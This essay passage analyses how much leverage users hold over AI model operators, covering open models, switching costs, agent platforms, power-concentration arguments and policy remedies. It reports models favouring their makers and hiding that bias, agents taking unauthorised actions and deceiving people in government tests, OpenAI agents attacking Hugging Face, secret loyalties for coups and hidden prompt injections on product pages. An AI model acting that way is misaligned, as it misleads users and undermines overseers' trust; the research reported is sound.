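Sharing also saves more money now than it did then. A server can read a model's parameters from memory once and use them to process many customers' requests at once, while a single owner's machine is idle most of the day. Baran expected private computers to prevail because the telephone line to a shared one would cost more than the computing. Sending a long report to a data centre now costs almost nothing, so cheaper chips may never make owning a frontier model cheaper than renting one.

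People could still come to own the models they use most. The Apple II was much weaker than a mainframe, but it could handle an office budget. If a model that runs on a laptop can do most of what somebody needs, it gives that person an alternative even if it is weaker than Claude.

### What is a better model worth?

Amazon's coding test shows how much leverage a cheaper and weaker model can provide. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Opus cost ten times as much. For simplicity, suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and $0.10 with Ergo, failures do no harm, and switching is free. If a finished task is worth V dollars, Anthropic's margin on each attempt is

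(0.85V − 1) − (0.65V − 0.10) = 0.20V − 0.90.

| Value of the task | Expected gain with Opus | Expected gain with Ergo | Anthropic's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | $2.825 | $2.825 | $0 |
| $5 | $3.25 | $3.15 | $0.10 |
| $50 | $41.50 | $32.40 | $9.10 |

For tasks worth less than $4.50, Ergo is already the better choice. A customer whose tasks are worth $5 would leave if Anthropic raised its price by more than ten cents, while one whose tasks are worth $50 would accept an increase of up to $9.10. Open models therefore give the least leverage to people with the most valuable tasks, who gain the most from AI.

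The break-even point depends heavily on the real prices. Ergo averaged $1.41 per task, so at ten times that price, Opus would cost about $14 and the break-even value would be about $64. Ergo would then be the better choice even for the $50 task.

If a customer can spot failures for free, Ergo can try again. Two independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time at an average cost of about 14 cents, which beats a single attempt with Opus. In practice, a model that fails a task once will often fail it again, so the second attempt would help less. And if each failure does $10 of damage, Opus's advantage grows by $2.

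The gap also varies widely between kinds of work. Ergo passed 20.5% of Amazon's longest coding tasks, while Opus passed 60.1%. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored slightly higher, with 74.2% to Opus's 71.3%. In *The Kimi K3 Moment* (2026), the programmer Stephen Bochinski similarly found Kimi K3 and Claude impossible to tell apart in everyday coding. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes a general pattern in which closed models make more valuable tasks possible, and open models make tasks much cheaper once they can do them.

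### What people leave behind

Switching can be very easy for software that sends a model one request at a time. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried the new model with an existing command that works with any service using OpenAI's request format. Each request contained everything the model needed, so there was no history to move.

Instructions refined for a particular model are harder to move. Bien, in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, ran the same podcast-summarising agent on Ergo and Opus 5.5. Both finished in under four minutes and chose the same title. Ergo cost at most $0.35 and Opus $1.04, but Opus followed the requested format more closely and produced 32 verified links to Ergo's 20. Opus also asked before including a personal detail about the guest, which Ergo included without asking. Bien had been improving the instructions with suggestions from Opus, so some of the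 difference may come from how well the instructions suited Opus. One episode is a very small test, but it shows why a business can't assume that a cheaper model will do the same job.

Suppose a firm spends $6,000 adapting its software to Ergo and runs 12,000 tasks over the following year. Switching therefore adds $0.50 per task, so Anthropic's margin on a $5 task rises from $0.10 to $0.60. The extra cost of leaving is lower when Anthropic retires a model, because customers must then test a replacement anyway.

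Memory and connected accounts make leaving harder for individuals. A chatbot may have learned a person's preferences over months of conversation, and an agent may have permission to use their email, calendar and bank account. The person can copy some of what the chatbot learned to a new service and grant the permissions again, but they may not know everything the old service stored or how it used that information.

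Businesses face the same problem on a larger scale as operators start to store the context their agents work from. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* describes a system that OpenAI and Amazon are building to track an agent's progress through long tasks. Developers won't have to send the whole history each time, but the operator will store it. Amazon is also the only outside cloud company that will sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents with shared context. A firm that builds on Frontier and later wants to leave will have to move that context as well as its instructions.

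### How the exits could close

Companies release open models because it suits them, and their interests may change. An open release could help Moonshot reach more customers than its own computers can serve, and Amazon can sell hosting and chips to people who want Ergo. If Moonshot had plenty of computers, it might prefer to keep those customers for itself. Some companies have already held back their better models. Meta let people download Llama 4 in 2025 but offered Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. People can now download Muse Spark Open, but it passed only 28% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as a question of money more than ability, since companies need revenue to pay for the next model.

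Governments could also stop users from leaving this way. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in August the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI. Within days, a ban could stop American hosts from offering Kimi, but it would be much harder to enforce against copies on private computers.

Closed laboratories may also find better ways to stop rivals from training on their models' answers (distillation), which their terms already forbid. Outsiders don't know how much distillation has contributed to open models, so it is hard to say how far those models would fall behind without it.

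People would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would become a weaker alternative as closed models improved. If Anthropic's next model passed 95% of Amazon's tasks at the same assumed price of $1 and no open model improved on Ergo, the margin on a $50 task would rise from $9.10 to $14.10.

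## Does AI differ from earlier technologies in ways that change the answer?

Most customers will probably keep renting the best AI models, at least for valuable work. The table compares these models with the earlier technologies on the six features.

| Feature | Frontier model used through an API | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy | No | Time-sharing |
| Ability to produce | Yes, but not competing models | iPhone apps |
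| Independent operators | Several close rivals, which share cloud hosts and a government | American radio networks |
| Exclusion of one user | Yes, by cancelling a key | PLATO |
| Later change or withdrawal | Yes, sometimes with little notice | Twitter's API |
| Legal duties | None to serve customers in the US; mostly about risk in the EU | Web hosts |

An open-weight model on the user's own hardware changes the answers on copying, exclusion and withdrawal, but the user has to accept a weaker model.

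Judging by these features alone, AI customers should have some leverage over any one operator, because its rivals sell models that are about as good. They should have much less leverage over a government that can restrict all the operators at once.

But AI may change some conditions that the earlier cases shared. Operators needed an audience or customers. Rulers and employers needed people to work, fight and carry out orders. A tool mostly did what its user wanted, and people could usually tell when an operator was treating them badly.

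### An operator that can do its customers' work

The operator of a frontier model could use it to compete with almost any of its customers. Earlier operators also used their own tools, as when printers published books on their own account and NBC broadcast its own programmes, but owning a press didn't help a printer practise law. A model's operator could also use stronger models and more computing power than most customers can get, as OpenAI's researchers already do.

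In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine predict that AI laboratories will collect rent from the whole economy by selling models to every kind of business, while trying to take over as much of that business as they can.

An operator with other uses for its computers also has less to fear from customers who leave, because their departure frees scarce chips. If a customer paid p a day and the company's next-best use of the chips is worth k, the company loses only

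p − k.

If p is $100 and k is $90, the company loses $10 a day when the customer leaves. If k rises to $120, the company gains $20 a day by turning the customer away.

k won't stay high for every chip. A laboratory's hundredth experiment of the day is probably worth less than its first, and someone may have to review the results. Laboratories also need revenue to pay for their chips. Anthropic's recent price cut suggests it still wants customers.

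### When rulers and employers need fewer people

Controlling a technology used to take a lot of cooperation. Charles V couldn't suppress Luther's pamphlets without the help of local princes. A network with 500 million users would need 20,000 to 30,000 censors at the rate a software supplier recommended for Chinese websites. An AI model could read the posts instead, so censorship would depend less on people who may have relatives among the protesters.

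Employers depend on cooperation too. Suppose an hour of somebody's work is worth $60 to a firm. If nobody else can do the work, the firm would pay up to $60 for that hour. If a model can do the same work for $5, the firm would pay no more than $5, even though the worker is as good as ever.

Drago and Laine argue that AI could affect rich countries as oil has affected many poor ones. In their account, governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government funded by oil needs taxpayers less, so it has less reason to build schools. AI could give governments and companies a similar income that wouldn't run out. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway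 and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Oil has affected countries very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers spend more on the public when they fear a revolt. Norway did better still, because it was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil.

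Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap drones to make revolts less of a threat, and they doubt that many countries can copy Norway. But they also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil avoided the political damage. That is encouraging for today's democracies, but it is only a partial test because even Norway's government still needed soldiers, police and officials.

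In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a gradual process that might leave no human in control. People influence the economy by working and buying, culture by creating things and choosing among them, and the state by voting and working for it. As AI takes over more of this activity, people lose influence, and a loss in one area can cause losses in the others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend money to influence policy and public opinion, which may make them richer still.

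*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses on people whose refusal can stop a seizure of power. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. A leader with AI systems that obeyed no one else wouldn't need such a unit's consent. Someone could also try to seize power by building a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army later adopts, or by getting exclusive use of a model that is very good at hacking and planning.

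The three arguments need different things to be true.

| Argument | What AI must replace | What else must happen | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine | Nearly all paid work | Governments and companies follow the money, and voters don't stop them | Owners of capital and the officials allied with them |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People's part in the economy, culture and the state | Competition keeps pushing people to hand over decisions | Possibly no human |
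| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar | Soldiers and officials who could refuse orders | A small group controls the systems, and nobody stops it in time | That small group |

The argument about coups therefore depends on the fewest people losing their jobs, and Drago and Laine's depends on the most. In an earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago put the chance that AI will outperform people at most valuable work within 20 years at over 90%. But for job losses on the scale his argument with Laine requires, AI would also have to be cheaper and more reliable than people, and robots would have to do the physical work.

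*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the idea that everyone could lose power. If wages disappear, the people who own the companies still receive the income. Only a few dozen people lead the main AI companies and governments, so they could agree to limit a ruinous competition. AI that served them faithfully would also warn them in time. The essay's rough guess is that, if AI does what its owners want, extreme concentration of power is ten times more likely than everyone losing power. That may be right, but people who live on wages could lose power in either case. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) adds that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

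### Who sets an agent's priorities?

OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to the broadcaster CNA, Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's competing agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

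Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a washing machine. The operator has already decided which shops the agent can reach, how it ranks what it finds and whether a shop can pay for a better position. The buyer can check the price of the machine the agent picked, but may never hear of the machines it didn't consider. If the agent spends $20 more than necessary, hardly anyone will notice. But if 10 million people each lost $20 on each of ten purchases a year, together they would lose $2 billion a year. An operator that makes its money from subscriptions has a reason to prevent this overspending, since customers who found out might leave.

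Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar contrast "platform agents", which companies control and design to serve their own interests, with "agent advocates", which act only for their users, as a lawyer should for a client (*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, 2025). An agent advocate could run on the user's own computer or in a private cloud. They expect most successful early agents to be platform agents, because the large platforms already have the users, the data and expensive investments to recover. A platform could also make its services work best with its own agents, which would make it harder for users to switch to another company's agent.

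Platforms may oppose even an agent that is loyal to its user. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, point out that Google earned $264 billion from advertising in 2024, and that an agent can fetch information without its user seeing an ad. Platforms can offer their own agents, but an Uber agent that only books rides can't plan a whole trip. Platforms can also charge for their APIs, as Reddit did, but this doesn't stop an agent that reads the screen and clicks buttons like a person. Lin and colleagues therefore expect some platforms to design pages that confuse agents without bothering people.

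Platforms can also go to court, which may be simpler. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser.

Agents need a common way to connect to calendars, shops and other services. Many use the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and gave to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Gamba and colleagues examined who controls it. Anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers publish notes of their meetings. But the foundation's board is made up of its top-tier funders: Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Users' organisations have no formal standing, and nobody can challenge a change on the grounds that it harms users. By contrast, the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees internet standards, tells designers to favour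 end users when interests conflict.

Gamba and colleagues see a pattern similar to the one that weakened ad blockers and closed off spam filtering, but that conclusion may be premature. The board's listed powers cover budgets, investments and membership, so its control over technical details is less direct, and the open licence lets anyone run their own software. A more immediate problem is that most agents run on an operator's computers and can connect only to services that the operator permits. Training the model to be more loyal wouldn't fix this, because a loyal agent still couldn't buy from a shop that the operator hasn't permitted.

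### Bias in favour of the maker

A model can also affect what people think of the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 news stories about controversies at those companies, using 25 different prompts, and scored how favourable the answers were. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results.

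Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were disproportionately gentle about their own company's controversies. If the models had no such bias, results this strong would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. They found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means that a model always defends its maker and always condemns the other companies. One story described a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a billing problem. Claude Opus 4.7 advised the reader to keep their subscription. Finke and Casper chose this example because the answer was unusually favourable.

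*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of financial advice in which a user thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI, although the bubble was the same. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that the estimate was biased. OpenAI's models showed no bias in this test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

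Betley and colleagues also had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse in one of two sets. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex.

The evidence is therefore more consistent for Claude than for OpenAI's models, whose results depended on the task. However, Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so their results can't be used to rank the companies. Many of the effects were also small. Neither study shows that a company introduced the bias on purpose. Finke and Casper think developers may have caused it by accident, or that it may have emerged in training as an unintended goal.

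Newspaper owners have slanted coverage in their own favour, but readers could compare two papers' front pages. Chatbots answer in private, and people word their questions differently, so a slight bias may show up only when a researcher compares thousands of answers. Bias could also affect whether people leave, since someone who asks Claude whether to cancel their Claude subscription may get advice that favours Anthropic. For now, they can easily ask a rival's model as well.

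### Slow adoption, rival laboratories and votes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much less disruption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and make sure the technology is safe enough to rely on. People would increasingly supervise AI instead of doing the tasks themselves, so they would keep some of their bargaining power.

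The programmers who wrote much more code with AI but released only somewhat more software fit this account well. AI laboratories fit it less well, since they are already handing a growing share of their research to agents. AI may also learn to do the supervising. Courts, hospitals and armies will probably move more slowly than laboratories, but they may not take decades.

Competition between laboratories is a better answer to worries about operators. If one laboratory keeps its best model to itself, or lets shops pay for its agent's recommendations, its rivals have a chance to take its customers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, treats who will gain from automation as a hard question that depends on several markets. It cites Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's article *AI Is Not A Natural Monopoly*.

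Competition among laboratories does not protect workers' leverage, though, and may reduce it. If it cuts the cost of replacing the worker in the earlier example from $5 an hour to $1, the firm will offer the worker even less.

Votes are a better answer to the loss of bargaining power at work. Many of the Americans who received relief money in the 1930s had no job and so no labour to withhold, but governors still wanted their votes. *How to Count AIs* argues more generally that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly doubts that governments represent people mainly because they tax them. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, cites research showing that citizens have views on how fast technology should change and on what terms, but it is less clear whether parties will act on them.

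AI could help voters as well. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that cheap agents could draft proposals and run campaigns for small citizens' groups, but that agents could also increase the influence of elites. Votes protect people only while officials count them honestly and soldiers accept the result, so elections are a weaker answer to the argument about coups than to Drago and Laine's argument about money.

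### Evidence that could settle the dispute

If Drago and Laine are right, we should expect pay to fall behind output wherever AI can do most of the work, and governments to invest less in people even when voters object. A rise in the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies would be weak evidence for their argument by itself, because a government could spend that money on its citizens, as Norway does with oil revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would look stronger if displaced workers found jobs supervising AI at similar pay, and if strikes still won concessions from firms that used AI heavily.

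It would help to know how much of their computing power operators keep for themselves and how long they use a model before selling it. A delay of a few months would leave customers with much the same choices as now. If several laboratories kept their best models private for years and used them to enter their customers' markets, earlier technologies would be a poor guide to AI.

Researchers could give Dots, Muse and an independent agent the same shopping list thousands of times. If an operator's agent regularly paid more at shops that had deals with the operator, it would be serving the operator at its users' expense. Repeating Finke and Casper's test on new models would show whether publicity and competition reduce the bias.

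The risk of a coup is the hardest to test, because decisive evidence might come too late. An early sign would be a government letting AI systems make arrests or use force with no subordinate who could refuse the order.

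## What could give users of AI services more leverage, and at what cost?

Windsurf lost most of its access to Claude with less than five days' notice, and no law gave it a right to longer notice. At least seven measures would give more leverage to customers like Windsurf or to the people who use their products, but most are still only proposals.

| Proposal | Main features it would change | Position in late 2026 |
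|---|---|---|
| A duty to serve without discrimination | Exclusion, legal duties | Proposed in the US |
| Notice, reasons and appeal before a cut-off | Exclusion, later withdrawal | EU law for online marketplaces, which may be repealed; part of a US bill on agents |
| Portable data and shared interfaces | Number of operators a user can realistically turn to | EU law for cloud services; US bill on agents |
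| A duty of loyalty for agents | Legal duties | US bill |
| Public computing and models | Number of operators, and working copies if the models are released | Funded in several countries on a modest scale |
| Guaranteed access for countries that host data centres | Later withdrawal, legal duties | Proposed; at least one project has promised priority |
| Release of open weights | Working copy, exclusion, later withdrawal | Some companies do it by choice |

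### The same terms for every customer

An essay in GeekWire compares AI to a hydroelectric dam, where a few parties own the turbines but anyone can plug into the grid. A utility generally has to serve everyone in its area on regulated terms, a protection that AI customers lack.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes something similar for companies that sell access to their models through an API. An operator couldn't unreasonably favour one customer over a similar one in access, price, speed or quality. The rule would also cover the operator's own products, so Anthropic would have to treat Windsurf much as it treats Claude Code. Operators could still charge more for a faster service, and could refuse customers involved in crime, security threats or the AI programmes of hostile countries.

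The proposal addresses conflicts of interest that have already appeared. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over its competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan don't claim that it has. They also cite press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, another company's coding assistant.

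English courts have imposed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the 14th century, and the US Congress imposed one on railways in 1887. Bell's common-carrier duties and Microsoft's 2002 settlement are closer precedents. The settlement gave large PC makers uniform terms but didn't make Windows cheaper.

Equal treatment protects captive customers only if enough others can leave. Suppose an operator makes $40 a month from each of 100 customers. Half would leave if the price rose by more than $10, while the rest would tolerate a rise of $50. If the operator can charge them differently, it can take the full amount from each group. If it must charge everyone the same, a $10 rise brings in

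100 × $50 = $5,000,

while a $50 rise drives half of them away and brings in

50 × $90 = $4,500.

The operator therefore chooses the smaller increase, which saves each captive customer $40. But if only 20 of the 100 could easily leave, the larger increase would bring in 80 × $90 = $7,200, and the rule would not protect anyone from it.

A duty to serve wouldn't increase the supply of chips. When capacity runs short, an operator would have to ration everyone by the same rules, so some customers would get less than they do now. A company might also keep its best model off the API, and the duty wouldn't apply to that model. Nor would the duty have prevented the June 2026 shutdown, because the government ordered it.

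Ramzanali and Rajan prefer an act of Congress, because a regulator's rule would end up in court and antitrust cases would deal with one company at a time. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) made the same demand in May in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, but Congress hasn't adopted it.

### Warning before a cut-off

A right to notice before losing access would be less ambitious and probably easier to enforce. Suppose a firm earns $2,000 a day from a product built on Claude and needs 30 days to move it to another model. With five days' notice, it loses 25 days of income, or $50,000, and perhaps some customers for good. With 30 days' notice, it loses only the cost of moving.

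The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 already generally requires online marketplaces and app stores to give a business 30 days' notice and a statement of reasons before they stop serving it. Most must also have a complaints procedure. The regulation covers services that connect businesses with consumers, so it probably doesn't help a firm that only buys answers from a model.

Even this protection may disappear. The European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation because newer digital laws have superseded it, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*. Göhsl (2026) points out that the Digital Markets Act still relies on some of the regulation's definitions. The repeal wasn't yet law in October 2026, when member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating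 stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Minitel is a good precedent for such rights, since its service providers could sue over arbitrary removal. Parler's case is less encouraging because an exception for rule-breaking overrode the notice period in its contract.

A notice requirement needs an exception, because an operator that discovers a hacking campaign can't give the hackers another month of access. A workable rule might let the operator suspend an account immediately for serious danger but require it to give specific reasons. Someone outside the company would have to decide the appeal within days, because a startup can lose its customers within weeks.

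### Data that can move and agents that can connect

The EU has gone furthest in making it easier to leave a provider. The core rules of its Data Act have applied since 12 September 2025 (Chizhik 2026, *EU Data Act Makes Cloud Portability Mandatory*). Customers of cloud and online software services can leave with at most two months' notice, and providers must typically complete the move within another 30 days, according to PYMNTS. A ban on switching charges takes full effect on 12 January 2027.

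The Act should cover many AI services sold as online software, but it removes only some of the cost of leaving. If a provider charges a firm $2,000 to export its data, and the firm then spends $6,000 adapting its instructions to a new model, the Act's ban on export charges saves the firm only the $2,000. cloudmagazin (2026) warns that a free export is of little use if only the old provider's software can read the file. Greenberg Traurig adds that it remains unclear whether customers can end a fixed-term contract early or only move their data. The European Commission has proposed exemptions for smaller providers and custom-made services.

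A person who switches to a new AI agent gains little if shops and social networks refuse to deal with it. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would let people appoint an agent to act for them on large platforms. Its stated aims, in the draft text from Warner's office, include reducing "consumer switching costs". According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), the draft applied to platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to give outside agents access equivalent to what their own agents get. A platform that turned an agent away would have to report its reasons, and the agent's provider could appeal.

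The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes how an agent would enter through a separate interface instead of posing as a human in a browser. Platforms could then recognise agents and set security requirements for them. The firm also warns that mandatory access could give attackers more ways in. For example, a seller could hide instructions on a product page to trick an agent into buying something or revealing personal data.

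Email shows that shared standards can work, but rival app stores have been slow to catch on in the EU and Japan, so early gains may be small. The agent bill was still in a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it.

### Making agents work for their users

Warner's bill would also forbid an agent to benefit itself at its user's expense or to use personal data for advertising. Users couldn't waive these protections. The agent would have to keep records of its actions and make them available to the user.

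*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) argues that both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent should owe users a duty of loyalty, particularly in areas such as finance and health. The paper considers disclosure too weak because a buyer told about a conflict of interest still can't see which products an agent left out. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, for example, doesn't tell people how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

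Lawyers and investment advisers already owe their clients a duty of loyalty. Europe's rules for robo-advisers are a less promising precedent, because they left the services a lot of discretion. Enforcing such a duty on AI services would take testing as well as paperwork, and a regulator could run the tests with repeated shopping lists like those suggested earlier.

The duty could make agents less accessible. Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to push companies away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees, which some people can't afford. The bill also leaves unclear how the traveller, hotel and agent's provider would divide the loss from an honest mistake, such as when someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one far beyond their budget.

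### Computers and models with public money behind them

Several governments have funded or planned AI computing projects. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024 that gives researchers computing time, some of it donated by companies. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that opened in Bristol in July 2025. California passed a law that September to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but made the work depend on later funding.

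A public model can give users more independence than public computing alone. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters. The largest version needs 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a high-end laptop. Users can run their own copy, but the model is much weaker than Claude or GPT.

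In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities, companies, governments and philanthropists would share computing, models and staff. It couldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets, but it might pursue ideas they overlook. Public money and open protocols produced a similar commons in the early internet.

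Cost is the main obstacle. OpenAI's median researcher was using $48,000 of AI a month in October 2026 at list prices. Giving 1,000 academics that much would cost

1,000 × $48,000 × 12 = $576 million a year.

Public funding can also come with political pressure, as PLATO's reportedly did. Having several independent funders would make threats to cut funding less effective, and researchers who already had a model's parameters could keep working after losing a grant.

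### A data centre in exchange for access

A country with land and electricity could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models before it let a company build a data centre. The contract might reserve some computing power for local users and require the operator to offer them new models on the same date and terms as customers in its home country. The country could then threaten to withhold permits or power if the operator broke the agreement.

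In July 2025, OpenAI and two partners announced a data centre in Narvik, Norway, and said Norwegian startups and researchers would have priority access to its computing power. Priority access is useful when chips are scarce, but it doesn't give users a lasting right to a particular model.

A country that hosts a data centre has much less control over it than Frederick of Saxony had over his printers. The operator can keep the model encrypted and switch it off from abroad, much as EchoStar could disable its customers' recorders. The host country's best alternative would be to run an open model on the same chips, if it had a legal right to use them.

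American law could still override a contract, since an order like the one of June 2026 reaches every country. A dependable guarantee would have to bind the US government as well as the operator. Countries without spare power or much money would have little to offer in exchange for such a guarantee.

### The case against releasing weights

Open weights would change more of the six features than any other remedy, because an operator can't shut off a model that people run themselves. Printed books and the Altair gave their owners similar protection. But current open models are months behind closed ones, and the largest need expensive machines. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Meta's Llama licences could let the company treat some large users worse than others.

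The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that people could misuse them. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) argues that developers should let people use powerful AI without handing over the system. A developer that runs the model can watch for dangerous requests, block individual users, give trusted users extra abilities and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. Someone who has the weights can often train the safeguards away in private. Shevlane's approach lets the public benefit from a model that would be too dangerous to release.

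Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that one company's poor decision to release a model's weights can create a risk in every country, with no way to retract the model. The developer also can no longer see who is using it or for what. Attackers might use an unprotected older model to break the safeguards on a newer one.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which attackers had used its AI to carry out much of the hacking. Because Anthropic ran the model, it could investigate the activity and close the accounts. Agents can also cause trouble without being asked to. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite British government tests in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 cases, including attempts to deceive real people.

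The option to stop a model is valuable even if most releases would be harmless. Suppose releasing its weights would bring benefits worth $100 million a month, but there is a 1% chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would do $100 billion of damage. If three months of controlled use had an even chance of revealing it, waiting would prevent expected damage of

0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $500 million

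at a cost of $300 million in delayed benefits. If the possible damage were $20 billion, waiting would prevent only $100 million and immediate release would be better. These numbers are invented, and much of the real dispute is about what they should be.

### Who watches the operator?

Konwinski accepts the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons but says concentrated control is itself a risk. When Anthropic secretly weakened answers for some AI researchers, he objected more to the company's assumption that it had the right to do so than to the decision itself. He also argues that "safety is error correction" and that this requires capable people outside the laboratories to find mistakes.

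Central control didn't prevent OpenAI's own agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face used an open model to help it respond. The operator, or a government that can command it, could also misuse central control to shut out political opponents.

The case for central control is therefore strongest for dangerous abilities such as designing a virus, where one failure could kill many people, and much weaker for summarising drug trials or drafting contracts. Restricting a whole model because of one ability gives the operator more power than that danger justifies, although abilities are hard to separate reliably, as Fable's blocked biology questions showed.

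### Releasing models in stages

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez (2026) argue for well-funded independent institutions that could study frontier models and advise governments, as an alternative to either trusting a few laboratories or releasing everything. They draw a comparison with medicine, where a company develops a drug but doesn't have the only say over whether it is safe.

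A company could apply this idea by releasing a model in stages. It might start with outside testers, then admit vetted users, then open the API to the public, and release the parameters last. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for expanding access, withdrawing it or refusing to release a model at all. Customers could then see what the company had to show before giving them access, and challenge a decision that broke the company's own rules.

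Outside reviewers need more than an ordinary account. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, suggest giving researchers the minimum access their work requires without making the model public. Asawa and Gonzalez add that reviewers aren't fully independent if the laboratory chooses them, limits their questions and can end their access.

American practice has included staged releases but no published criteria, as the limited first release of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026 and declined to publish it.

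Companies' own promises may not be enough either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. In September 2026 senators were discussing a law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Such a law could make safety promises enforceable, but it would also give more power to the office that restricted Fable. Public standards and quick access to the courts would reduce the risk of abuse.

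### Remedies that work against each other

Staged release requires a company to identify its users, so that it can give a hospital's virus researchers more access than an anonymous stranger. But the same identity check makes it easier to exclude a critic, a competitor's employee or everyone from one country. Warner's bill raises a similar problem, since the Federal Trade Commission would register providers of agents and could remove them from the register.

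A record of every shop an agent visited, message it sent and appointment it booked could support a user's complaint that the agent acted against their interests, but it could also help a government investigate that user. Keeping the records on the user's own device would reduce that risk, but the operator would then have less information for detecting attacks spread across many accounts.

A duty to serve could conflict with safety too. Operators may have to keep supplying customers they reasonably distrust if the security exception is narrow, but a broad exception lets them describe a commercial decision as a security measure. A court might struggle to tell the difference in a case like Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies.

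Having someone other than the operator verify users could reduce some of the tension over identity. A university or professional body could check a researcher's qualifications and issue a digital credential that proved eligibility without revealing the researcher's name to the operator. The operator could still block the credential after misuse, but would find it harder to single out a known critic. Investigators would need a way to learn the researcher's identity in serious cases, and whoever held that information would become another gatekeeper.
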